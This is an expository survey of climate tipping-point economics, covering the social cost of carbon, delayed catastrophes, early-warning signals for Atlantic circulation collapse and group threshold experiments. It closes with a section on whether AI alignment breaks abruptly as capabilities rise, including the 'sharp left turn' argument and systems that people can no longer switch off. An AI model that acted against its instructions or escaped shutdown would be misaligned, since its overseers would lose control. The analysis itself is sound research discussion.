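The figures are optimal carbon taxes or social costs of carbon, in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. The 2016 figures are for emissions in 2010 and the others are for emissions in 2005, so the ratios are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

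### A smaller estimate and the dispute over it

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, estimated a much smaller number. They reviewed 52 economic studies of tipping points and found 21 that represented the underlying physics at least in simplified form. They copied the components for eight tipping points from these studies and combined them in one model, which calculates damage country by country. Emissions follow a fixed scenario, so no planner adjusts policy to the risk.

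The eight tipping points together raise the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from $52 to $65 per ton of carbon dioxide. More than half of the increase comes from methane frozen under the ocean floor, which adds 13.1 percent. Thawing permafrost adds 8.4 percent. Neither is among the five in DSICE. The four tipping points in both models (the Atlantic circulation, the two ice sheets and the Amazon) add only 3.4 percent in total when Dietz and colleagues model each separately.

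The gap comes largely from what counts as damage. In the 2016 DSICE study, a reorganization of the Atlantic circulation eventually reduces world output by 15 percent. In the model by Dietz and colleagues, a slowdown of the circulation lowers the social cost of carbon by 1.4 percent because it spares some countries harmful warming. For the Amazon, Dietz and colleagues used DSICE's figure of 50 billion tons of carbon released but not its 5 percent loss of output, since they counted only the carbon's effect on the climate. In their model, that release raises the social cost of carbon by 0.1 percent.

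When Dietz and colleagues varied all their uncertain assumptions together, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by an expected 42.8 percent, and at least doubled it in about a tenth of the runs. Greater risk aversion gives those runs more weight, and in one setting it raised the expected increase to 58.2 percent. If warming slows economic growth permanently instead of reducing output year by year, tipping points add 87 percent to a social cost that is already in the thousands of dollars.

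Keen and colleagues objected in a letter that neither the study's procedures nor its conclusions made sense. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered that the critics seemed to assume the true damage must be larger. They agreed that their figures were probably too low, as the original paper had said, because the literature omits some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. But they defended the model as a foundation to which others could add the missing parts.

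The 25 percent is therefore best read as the cost of the effects that economists had modeled by 2021, and a low figure for the Amazon mostly reflects how little of the harm anyone had counted. This does not show that the DSICE figures are right, because DSICE fills the same gap with assumed round percentages of world output, and its results rise or fall roughly in proportion to those percentages.

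## Thresholds whose crossing is noticed late

The planner in Lemoine and Traeger's model can treat past temperatures as safe because it would notice immediately after crossing a threshold. The Greenland ice sheet, however, could pass its threshold decades before anyone could tell.

Liski and Salanié (2026) model this delay in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. A planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the air. Raising the stock past an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which strikes after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but not its triggering. The planner cannot stop a triggered catastrophe, but it may be less harmful if the stock is lower when it strikes. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back while the ice holds, and the harm when it breaks depends on the distance to the shore.

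*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) studies a related case in which passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely. In both models, the best policy depends on the stock's current level and how it got there.

### What a quiet year reveals

Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not struck yet, the legacy of the past. It can be written as:

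L = A / (A + B)

If the catastrophe has not yet struck, the odds that the world has crossed the threshold are A to B. A is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the stock's highest level so far and that the catastrophe has still not struck. B is the prior probability that the threshold lies above that level. After a crossing, the model gives the catastrophe the same chance of striking each year until it strikes. If α is that yearly rate, the average delay is 1/α years, and the chance that the catastrophe has not struck within n years of a crossing is exp(−αn). As long as the stock does not exceed its previous peak, B stays the same and A is multiplied by exp(−α) each year, so the odds are too.

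Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3°C, the world has just warmed quickly from 1 to 1.5°C, and the average delay is 40 years. The chance that the world has already crossed is 25 percent. If the temperature then stays at 1.5°C and nothing happens, the chance falls slowly:

| Quiet years at 1.5°C | Chance that the world has already crossed | Chance that the catastrophe strikes in the next year |
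|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.62% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.51% |
| 40 | 11% | 0.27% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.07% |

A decade without signs of tipping therefore only partly rules out a threshold within the temperatures already explored. Each tenth of a degree between 1 and 1.5°C starts with a 5 percent chance of containing the threshold and still has a 4.1 percent chance ten years later. Lemoine and Traeger's planner would put that chance at zero from the start of the decade.

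If the world warms by another 0.2°C during the quiet decade, the chance that it has crossed the threshold rises from 25 to 30 percent, because the new warming raises the chance by more than the quiet decade lowers it. If the average delay is 500 years, as it might be for an ice sheet, a quiet decade at a constant temperature lowers the chance only from 25 to 24.6 percent. These calculations also assume that the planner knows the average delay. A planner who doesn't would have to consider that a long quiet period might only mean that the delay is long.

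The chance that the world has already crossed the threshold also depends on how fast it warmed. In the 2020 version of the paper, Liski and Salanié note that a stock that rose quickly provides less information about safety than one that rose slowly to the same level. If warming from 1 to 1.5°C had taken 50 years at a steady pace, that chance would be 16 percent rather than 25 percent on reaching 1.5°C. Two planners who face the same temperature and started with the same beliefs can therefore have good reason to choose different policies.

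### The older models as limiting cases

If the delay is zero, the planner notices a crossing immediately, so L is always zero and the model becomes a pure threshold model like Lemoine and Traeger's. If the planner instead knows that the catastrophe is coming, L is 1, and the chance that it hasn't happened after t years is exp(−αt). The risk is then the same every year, as it is in DSICE at a steady temperature. Between these extremes, the yearly risk at a constant temperature starts above zero and declines, as in the last column of the table.

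Liski and Salanié therefore read models with a yearly risk of catastrophe as assuming that something has already triggered it. This reading fits DSICE only loosely, because DSICE's planner can postpone or even prevent tipping by lowering the temperature, while Liski and Salanié's planner can do neither once the stock has crossed the threshold.

The two older approaches also give the planner different reasons for restraint, and Liski and Salanié combine them in one condition. Let G(Q) be the net benefit of a slightly higher stock when there is no danger of catastrophe. When a catastrophe's harm depends little on the stock at the time it strikes, the planner lets the stock grow until:

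G(Q) = α/(α + δ) × [ (1 − L) × ρ(Q) × D(Q) + L × D′(Q) ]

D(Q) is the loss if the catastrophe strikes at stock Q, D′(Q) is how much that loss grows with each unit of stock, and ρ(Q) is the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold, given that the world hasn't crossed it yet. The planner considers only the danger of triggering a catastrophe when L is 0, and only how much a larger stock would worsen the coming catastrophe when L is 1.

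The factor in front accounts for the delay, and δ is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 2 percent a year and an average delay of 40 years, the factor is 0.56, so the planner counts a triggered catastrophe at little more than half its full cost. Taken alone, the delay is a reason to emit more. Liski and Salanié (2019) describe such a planner as living on "borrowed time" in an early draft of *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*.

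### When to cut first and relax later

A high legacy can make the planner either reckless or careful. If cutting emissions would hardly soften the catastrophe, a planner who believes one is probably coming keeps emitting to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and in their model it follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A fatalistic planner may let temperatures rise further in a world that has warmed quickly than in one that warmed slowly.

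The opposite happens if the loss rises steeply with the stock. Liski and Salanié work this out for a carbon budget, the total amount the world can emit before it triggers a catastrophe. They assume that past emissions have already gone further than a well-informed planner would have taken them. If the legacy of those emissions is low, the planner stops adding to cumulative emissions. If it is high enough, the planner first reduces cumulative emissions as fast as possible, by removing more carbon than the world emits, then lets them rise back to their old peak and holds them there. A higher legacy makes this process longer but doesn't change the final level.

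The example with 1.5°C of warming shows why the cut is temporary. Suppose that staying a little below 1.5°C costs 0.25 a year and would reduce the loss by 60 if the catastrophe struck. In the first year, the chance of catastrophe is 0.62 percent, so the expected benefit is 0.37 and the planner cuts the temperature. After about 20 years without a catastrophe, the chance has fallen to 0.42 percent and the benefit to 0.25, so the planner lets the temperature return to 1.5°C. The return cannot trigger anything that the earlier warming didn't, because the temperature has already been that high.

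In this example, a planner who drew no conclusions from quiet years would keep the risk at 0.62 percent and never relax. The planner cuts emissions in response to the danger that past emissions created, and learning ends the cut. Liski and Salanié don't solve their model for a planner who expects to learn nothing, so their results don't measure how much expecting to learn changes the size of the first cut.

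In the 2020 version, they suggest that most climate models, including Lemoine and Traeger's, belong to the case in which the loss rises steeply. Their own simple climate model can fall on either side, depending on how much worse the catastrophe makes climate damage and how likely further emissions are to trigger it. In this model, a planner also has much less reason to cut emissions now if the catastrophe will take a long time to strike, even if it is certain to come. Suppose that the catastrophe quadruples the damage from each ton of carbon in the air, that nature removes 1 percent of the excess carbon each year, and that the discount rate is 2 percent. By their formula, a planner who knew that the catastrophe would strike in 40 years on average would aim for 42 percent of the carbon stock that would be best without it. If the average delay were 500 years, the planner would aim for 84 percent.

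### A planner with an unreliable alarm

Until the catastrophe strikes, Liski and Salanié's planner learns only that it has not happened yet. In *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, Tankov and De Angelis consider a planner who has noisy measurements. The carbon budget that remains before tipping is uncertain, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether tipping has occurred. They assume that people are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping but fear the physical risks that follow it. The planner switches between policies according to how much of the budget remains and how likely it seems that the world has already tipped.

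The best policy in this model alternates between strong and weak periods. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the world has tipped and finds a strong policy worthwhile only above 40 percent. A measurement arrives that is twice as likely if the world has tipped as if it hasn't. The planner's estimate rises to 46 percent, and the planner tightens policy. The next measurement is half as likely if the world has tipped as if it hasn't, so the estimate returns to 30 percent and the planner loosens policy again, even though the climate may not have changed.

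In Liski and Salanié's model, while the stock stays below its record, seeing no sign of a crossing can only lower the legacy, so one cut in emissions and one relaxation are enough. Noisy measurements can move beliefs in either direction any number of times. But the alternation between cutting and relaxing also depends on the preferences Tankov and De Angelis assume. A planner who put more weight on preventing tipping would have a reason to keep emissions low even when the measurements were reassuring. Frequent switching would also be expensive if rapid changes in investment are as costly as Bauer and colleagues assume.

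### How early-warning statistics work

The most studied kind of warning for the Atlantic overturning circulation is a set of statistics that should change as the threshold approaches. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are near a tipping point, which scientists call critical slowing down. Similarly, if a bowl slowly becomes shallower, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back to the bottom after a small push.

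The disturbances themselves come from weather and other random influences, so nobody has to push the system to measure its recovery. If r is the rate of recovery, σ the strength of the random disturbances and Δt the time between measurements, then for small fluctuations:

Variance = σ² / (2r)

Autocorrelation = exp(−r × Δt)

If the recovery rate r halves, the variance doubles, because the effects of disturbances accumulate when the system recovers more slowly. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before, also rises. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a month, the autocorrelation between monthly readings rises from 0.61 to 0.78.

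*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used these statistics to estimate a date for the collapse. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record, so the paper used sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 instead. It subtracted twice the change in the global average to allow for general warming. Both the variance and the autocorrelation of the resulting record had risen.

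To turn the rise into a date, they had to assume how the recovery rate falls on the way to the threshold. They chose the simplest common type of tipping point, near which the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance. They also assumed that whatever is pushing the circulation moves it toward the threshold at a steady pace. On those assumptions, they estimated that a collapse would come around the middle of the century, with a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109. (A later study, *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), quotes their estimate as 2057, with a range of 2025 to 2095.)

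They also calculated how much warning such statistics could give. With 50 years of data in each estimate, a rise in variance becomes reliably detectable about 60 years before the threshold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would take about 75 years of data. However, each estimate describes the middle of its 50-year period, so the data for the first reliable variance estimate would not be complete until about 35 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years or so, a random fluctuation may tip the circulation before it reaches the threshold. The warning is therefore a few decades at most, even if every assumption in the method is correct.

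### Why the dates are not reliable

Maya Ben-Yami and co-authors objected in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024) that nobody can reliably extrapolate tipping dates, even if a tipping point is approaching. They cited the assumptions behind any extrapolation, the use of a single indirect record to represent a whole system, and the uneven quality of historical data.

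The assumptions alone can move the estimated date of crossing by decades. Suppose that the recovery rate has halved over 70 years. If it falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold, three quarters of the distance is already gone, and the rest will take another 23 years. If it falls in direct proportion to the distance, only half is gone, and the threshold is 70 years away. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) explains that some simple models of the Atlantic circulation lose stability in the second way. The historical record doesn't establish which kind of model is right.

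The choice of record matters because slowing down may appear in some measurements and not in others. Lohmann notes that in several models even the strength of the circulation gives no statistical warning before a collapse, so a perfect hundred-year record of it might have been no more useful than a record of sea surface temperatures. In observations of temperature and salinity, variability has risen in some places and fallen in others nearby, and Lohmann calls the current evidence for early-warning signals highly uncertain.

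Ships covered the ocean unevenly in the nineteenth century, and researchers have filled the gaps with estimates. As a record becomes more complete, its variance can change because of the measurements rather than the ocean. According to *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of the field, ocean observations are still sparse, with large gaps in remote regions and the deep sea.

Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) looked for a warning with a clearer physical cause in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model until the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsed. The amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse. The usual statistical warning signs gave different results depending on which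 years before the collapse they analyzed. Reconstructions of the present ocean, which combine observations with a model, indicated that the real circulation is heading toward tipping.

*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* used the same climate model to find the best warning signal, the salinity near that southern edge. From reconstructions of the real ocean, it then estimated a collapse between 2037 and 2064, with an average of 2050, and put the probability of a collapse before 2050 at 59 percent, plus or minus 17 points. This range looks much narrower than the one from 2023, partly because it covers 80 percent of the probability instead of 95. The estimate also relies on one model to identify the right measurements, and Lohmann cautions that the quantity that slows down in a model may not be the one that slows down in the real ocean.

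### Newer measurements and models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the circulation is weakening and perhaps losing stability, but it has not settled when or whether it will collapse. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), including Ben-Yami, conclude in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* that the circulation is moving toward its threshold. This is consistent with the remaining uncertainty, because researchers can detect that a system is losing stability without being able to predict when it will tip.

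van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, propose a more visible sign. In a detailed ocean simulation with slowly increasing fresh water, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras on the US east coast first drifted north and then jumped 219 kilometers north within two years. The circulation collapsed a few decades later. Satellites have recorded a northward drift there since 1993, and temperatures below the surface show one since 1965. This is indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening, but the drift is only the gradual part of the simulated sequence. The simulation also left out the atmosphere's response and pushed the ocean slowly, so the real interval between a jump and a collapse could be different.

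Other results point toward stability. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, a 2026 study, notes that researchers have recently identified mechanisms that should stabilize the circulation. Lohmann lists several, including meltwater from Antarctica, warming of the Indian Ocean and slower melting of Greenland as the circulation weakens. Current climate models consistently project that the circulation will weaken until 2100. None of the models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed in its last report showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel had only medium confidence in that finding, down from high confidence earlier. Some models of the same generation show a collapse within the next two centuries. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen say that climate models may be biased toward too much stability.

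Direct measurements will take time to help. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that the monitoring array in place since 2004 needs 29 to 67 years of data to detect a decline with 90 percent confidence, which it would have between 2033 and 2071. Showing that a threshold is near is harder than detecting a decline.

### How much warning a policymaker could count on

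Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) give the longest estimate of warning time in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*. In their climate model, the statistics gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Nobody has a record that long or could obtain one in time. The strength of the signal also varied with latitude.

The pace of warming is a more basic problem for early-warning statistics, which assume that the system stays close to equilibrium while conditions change slowly. Greenhouse gases are rising fast compared with the deep ocean's response. Lohmann simulated a simple system pushed quickly past the threshold at which its old state ceases to exist. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the variance and autocorrelation rose strongly only just before the system visibly tipped, long after it had crossed the threshold. In the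 real world we can observe only one run, so the signal would be even weaker.

A real warning could also precede a change less serious than a full collapse. Slowing down looks much the same before a large change and a small one. In one model Lohmann describes, the circulation can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another. Telling which change is coming requires a realistic model, and the statistics were meant to avoid the need for one.

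A late warning may still be useful. Lohmann notes that a system can stay near its old state for an unpredictable time after passing the threshold, and that reversing the pressure during this period can sometimes bring it back. Liski and Salanié rule this out, since a triggered catastrophe always occurs in their model. If a return is possible, reducing the pressure early is worth more than Liski and Salanié calculate for a planner who may have unknowingly crossed the threshold, because it could prevent the catastrophe as well as soften it.

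A policymaker therefore cannot count on any warning before the Atlantic circulation crosses its threshold. A few decades' warning is possible if the changes are slow and the right measurements exist, but it takes roughly that long to replace power plants and for the warming already under way to play out. The warning would probably be a rise in an uncertain probability, without a date, and governments would still have to agree to act on it. No existing method can guarantee a warning about the Atlantic before an anticipation window like the one in MIND opens, so plans should still work if the warning comes too late or not at all.

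## Group experiments with an uncertain threshold and early warnings

Every model so far has a single planner who pays for abatement and receives all of its benefits. In reality, many governments would have to share the cost of staying below a climate threshold, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Researchers study this problem with the catastrophe avoidance game. Each player in a group starts with some money and decides how much of it to put into a common account. These contributions represent abatement. If the total reaches a threshold, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose a large sum, including those who contributed. The threshold is an amount of abatement, so a high threshold corresponds to a climate that tips at a low temperature.

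### What one more chip is worth

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and represented ordinary abatement, while the other ten cost €1 each and represented removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05, which represented the benefit of reducing gradual warming. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

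Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centered on 150, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real money.

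The cheap chips add up to only 100 per group, so avoiding the loss for certain always requires expensive ones. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip in that range lowers the chance of falling short by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to a player who would lose €15. If the range is 140 to 160, the same chip lowers the chance by only a twentieth and is worth €0.75. Buying it is then a bad deal for the player, and the break-even point lies in between:

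Break-even width = loss per player / net cost of a chip = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

For the group, the chip is always worth its cost. It costs €1 and returns €0.50 across the ten players, so the net cost is €0.50. Even when the range is 100 to 200, it prevents an expected loss of €1.50. A single planner in charge of all ten accounts would therefore pay for complete safety in every version of the game.

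When the threshold is known, one player's contribution can decide whether the group reaches it. If the other nine contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and save €15. But if the others contribute nothing, one player's chips achieve nothing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because players want to contribute if they expect enough others to. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the same reasoning to large emitters such as China and the United States. Beyond the break-even width, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed but each player gains by holding back.

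### What the groups did

Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the calculation predicts.

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Average proposal for the group | Average contribution by the group | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Depends on the others | 152 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% |
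| 140–160 | €0.75 | 161 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 163 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 166 | 77 | 18% | None for certain, one with a 7% chance |

As the range widened, players proposed more and contributed less. In a questionnaire afterward, players facing the three wider ranges said they had made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Players still gave more than zero, the amount pure self-interest predicts, partly because the cheap chips cost almost nothing. With the widest range, the most common contribution was ten chips.

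In McInerney and Keller's runs, uncertainty weakened abatement because a single planner no longer found it worth the cost. In these experiments, the group would still do best by guaranteeing safety, but groups fail because no player has enough reason to pay for it.

### Uncertainty about the loss does less harm

The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 come from an earlier experiment, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. In that experiment, uncertainty about the threshold's location undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about how much players would lose left it largely intact.

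The players' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20. The expected loss is still €15, and the tenth player can still prevent it for €6. Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore doesn't make any player's contribution less decisive. Learning about the loss could matter if it changed the expected loss. If players learned they would lose €30, the break-even width would double to 31.6 chips, and self-interest could support cooperation even with a range of 135 to 165.

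Players may do even worse when they know neither the threshold nor how likely its possible values are. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded with a known threshold, and this kind of uncertainty did the most harm. Groups did better when players signaled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

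In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage. This is some evidence against the view in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) that deep uncertainty makes tipping points ineffective for triggering action. However, the players were students who knew the exact range of possible thresholds, which is a much simpler kind of uncertainty than governments face.

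### A warning halfway through

In the one-round game, the uncertainty never changes. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when a warning narrows the range of possible thresholds during play. The researchers recruited 240 people at an Australian university and put them into groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, players lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

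Ten groups knew the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of those thirty received a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 (within 30 percent of $120), and another ten received one that narrowed it to $108–132 (within 10 percent).

| What the group knew | Average contribution by the group | Groups giving at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
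|---|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The more precise warning restored contributions to the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. Contributions jumped in the sixth round and then gradually declined. The less precise warning had no significant effect. With only ten groups of each kind, even the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance, so the experiment is much better evidence that a precise warning raises contributions than that it prevents the catastrophe.

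The value of one more dollar again helps explain the pattern. Suppose a group has given $120, so each player has $20 left on average and would lose $18 of it if the group fell short of the threshold. With the narrow range, another dollar lowers the chance of that loss by 1/24, which is worth 75 cents to the player who gives it. With the wider range, it is worth 25 cents, and with no warning, 7.5 cents. A kept dollar is worth 55 cents, because the player has an even chance of losing 90 percent of it, so giving the dollar is worthwhile only with the narrow range.

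Groups without a warning gave about $101, close to the $107 that would maximize the group's expected earnings, so they were not simply free riding. Even a single planner deciding for the group would have accepted a substantial risk, because guaranteeing safety would have required all $240 that the group owned. After the less precise warning, however, the best choice for the group was to give the full $156 and keep $14 each for certain. By giving $109 instead, players could expect to keep only about $9 each.

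After the precise warning, most groups also gave too little to guarantee safety. Only 20 percent reached the $132 needed, although this required just $22 from each player. At a total of $120, a player would keep $11 on average, compared with a certain $18 at $132. But a player no longer gains individually by giving more once the total reaches about $125, which is close to what the groups gave.

How precise a warning must be depends on how much each party would lose and what it must pay to reduce the risk, so the 10 percent figure is not a general rule. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie between 140 and 160, which is within 7 percent of the average. Neither game uses estimates of these losses and payments for real countries.

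The warning in this experiment also came as a surprise, so the results show how people respond to a warning once it arrives, but not how expecting one changes what they do beforehand. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that knowing a warning might come could make it more effective or encourage wishful thinking. Waiting for the warning would have been risky in this game, because six players can give at most $120 in the last five rounds, and a group that had given nothing before the warning could no longer reach $132. Early contributions keep the safe option open, as in Case A of the two-period example.

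### A warning that the threshold is closer

A real warning might reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and the other rules were much the same. Groups that would receive a warning were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds, some learned that it lay between 135 and 165, and others that it lay between 145 and 155, so the expected threshold rose from 100 to 150. The remaining groups received no warning and faced a range of either 50 to 150 or 100 to 200 throughout.

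Before the warning, groups that would receive one contributed about as much as groups that never would, and less than groups that faced the higher range of 100 to 200 from the start. After the warning, they contributed significantly more than either, and their totals caught up with those of the groups facing the higher range.

Most groups still fell short of 150 tokens. Only 28 percent reached it after the less precise warning and 36 percent after the more precise one, compared with 28 percent of groups that had faced the higher range from the start. These differences are too small to show that either warning helped groups reach 150 tokens. The more precise warning may have helped groups reach the old expected threshold of 100 tokens. All groups that received it did so, compared with 80 percent of groups that kept the original range, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

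Lost time was part of the difficulty. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group needed at least 50 by the halfway point to reach the new expected threshold of 150, and at least 65 to be certain of safety after the less precise warning. Groups began at a pace consistent with giving about 60 tokens in the first half, which would be best for the group under the original range. A group that had given 60 then needed to give 90 of the remaining 100 to reach 150. Giving more at first, in case of bad news, would have made the task easier.

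People may also fail to cooperate when avoiding the loss takes most of what they have, even if they know exactly where the threshold is. Every group with a known threshold of 100 reached it, but only 64 percent of groups did when they knew from the start that it was 150. Reaching 100 leaves each player with 20 tokens. Reaching 150 leaves each with 10, compared with 4 for a player who gives nothing and suffers the loss.

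### From players to governments

These games are good evidence that the width of the uncertainty can change how people act, because the researchers assigned most groups to conditions at random. They are much weaker evidence about governments or companies. Each player decided alone and risked at most a few tens of dollars. A government answers to voters and industries and may have far more to lose, while a company, such as an AI developer, may also lose business to a rival if it holds back.

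*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies, of which 92 used only students and 21 included people such as policymakers or residents of communities affected by climate change. Most games start with no history between the players, whereas governments already know that others have done too little. Players also usually pay into a fund, while climate policy often requires people to give up something they already do, such as flying. Two of the studies compared cooperation in a game with donations for carbon credits, and found that cooperation in the game may not predict donations well.

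Experienced negotiators may behave differently from students, but not necessarily more selfishly. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, studied 102 people with an average of 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. In their game, one player proposes how to split a $100 lottery prize, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. On average, the negotiators offered $43 and would accept no less than $31, while students offered $39 and would accept no less than $25. Governments might therefore reject a climate agreement that benefits them if they consider its burdens unfair. However, the game has no threshold, so it doesn't test whether negotiators would handle an uncertain one better than students do.

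The players also knew that the warning was true and exactly how much it narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Governments would have to judge a disputed signal. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual statistics can have explanations other than an approaching tipping point.

However, governments can penalize countries that don't cooperate, whereas the players had no way to punish anyone who broke a promise. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the substances it controls with countries that stay outside it. This gives each country a reason to join even if its own emissions make little difference. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate agreements need similar enforcement when the threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to keep countries cooperating.

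## Whether AI alignment becomes abruptly harder as capabilities rise

The climate models and the group experiments include a threshold by assumption, but researchers disagree about whether AI alignment has one. Developers train a system to behave as they intend, test it, and then apply much the same methods to a more capable system. An alignment threshold would be a level of capability above which those methods suddenly stopped working.

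### What would have to jump

The disagreement is about the chance that methods which worked on weaker systems fail on the next, stronger one:

h = P( methods fail at c + Δ, given that they worked at every level up to c )

Here c is the capability of the strongest system so far, and Δ is the size of the next step. The danger comes from moving to a new level of capability, so this is a step hazard, like the risk in Lemoine and Traeger's model.

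Suppose a developer builds ten systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and measures how often each one acts against its instructions. If alignment gets harder gradually, the rate might be 1 percent for the first system, 2 percent for the second and 10 percent for the tenth. If there is a threshold, the rate might stay at 1 percent for the first six systems and reach 80 percent for the seventh. After five systems, the developer in the gradual case has seen the trend and can slow down or look for better methods, while the developer in the threshold case has seen only good results and has no warning of the jump.

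Even if alignment gets harder only gradually as capabilities rise, a jump in capability could bring many more failures in a single step, because Δ is large when a new system can do far more than the last one. The consequences of failure could also jump while difficulty stays the same. Suppose alignment fails in 2 percent of systems at every capability level, and a failure causes a loss of 1 while people can still switch the system off and 10,000 once they can't. The expected loss per system then rises from 0.02 to 200.

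If only the consequences of failure jump, developers can still use experience with weaker systems to estimate how often stronger ones will fail, and they need to get that rate very low in advance. If alignment itself abruptly becomes harder, estimates based on that experience will be too low.

### Capabilities that generalize further than alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that AI capabilities would jump and that alignment would abruptly become harder as a result. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects AI systems at some point to start working very well in areas far from their training, including some that would let them reshape the world, as humans can and chimpanzees cannot. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the systems' alignment not to carry over to the new areas. In a follow-up post, he adds that the turn would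 probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

The reasoning depends on failure correcting a system's false beliefs but not its goals. If a system is wrong about chemistry, its reactions will fail whatever its goals are, which pushes it toward better reasoning. But its plans can still succeed when its goals differ slightly from its developers' goals, so it gets no such correction. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. Then people used the same intelligence that took them to the moon to develop contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children.

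The analogy to evolution is a single case. AI developers can at least try to inspect their systems, notice a coming failure and retrain them, whereas natural selection had no way to do this before humans invented contraception. Soares also summarizes the prediction without giving a full argument for it.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the debate and sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The main argument is that judging is usually easier than doing, as when someone who can't compose a symphony can still tell whether they like one. Similarly, a system that has learned what people approve of could apply that knowledge in a new area before it becomes skilled there. In that case, h would stay low even if capability jumped.

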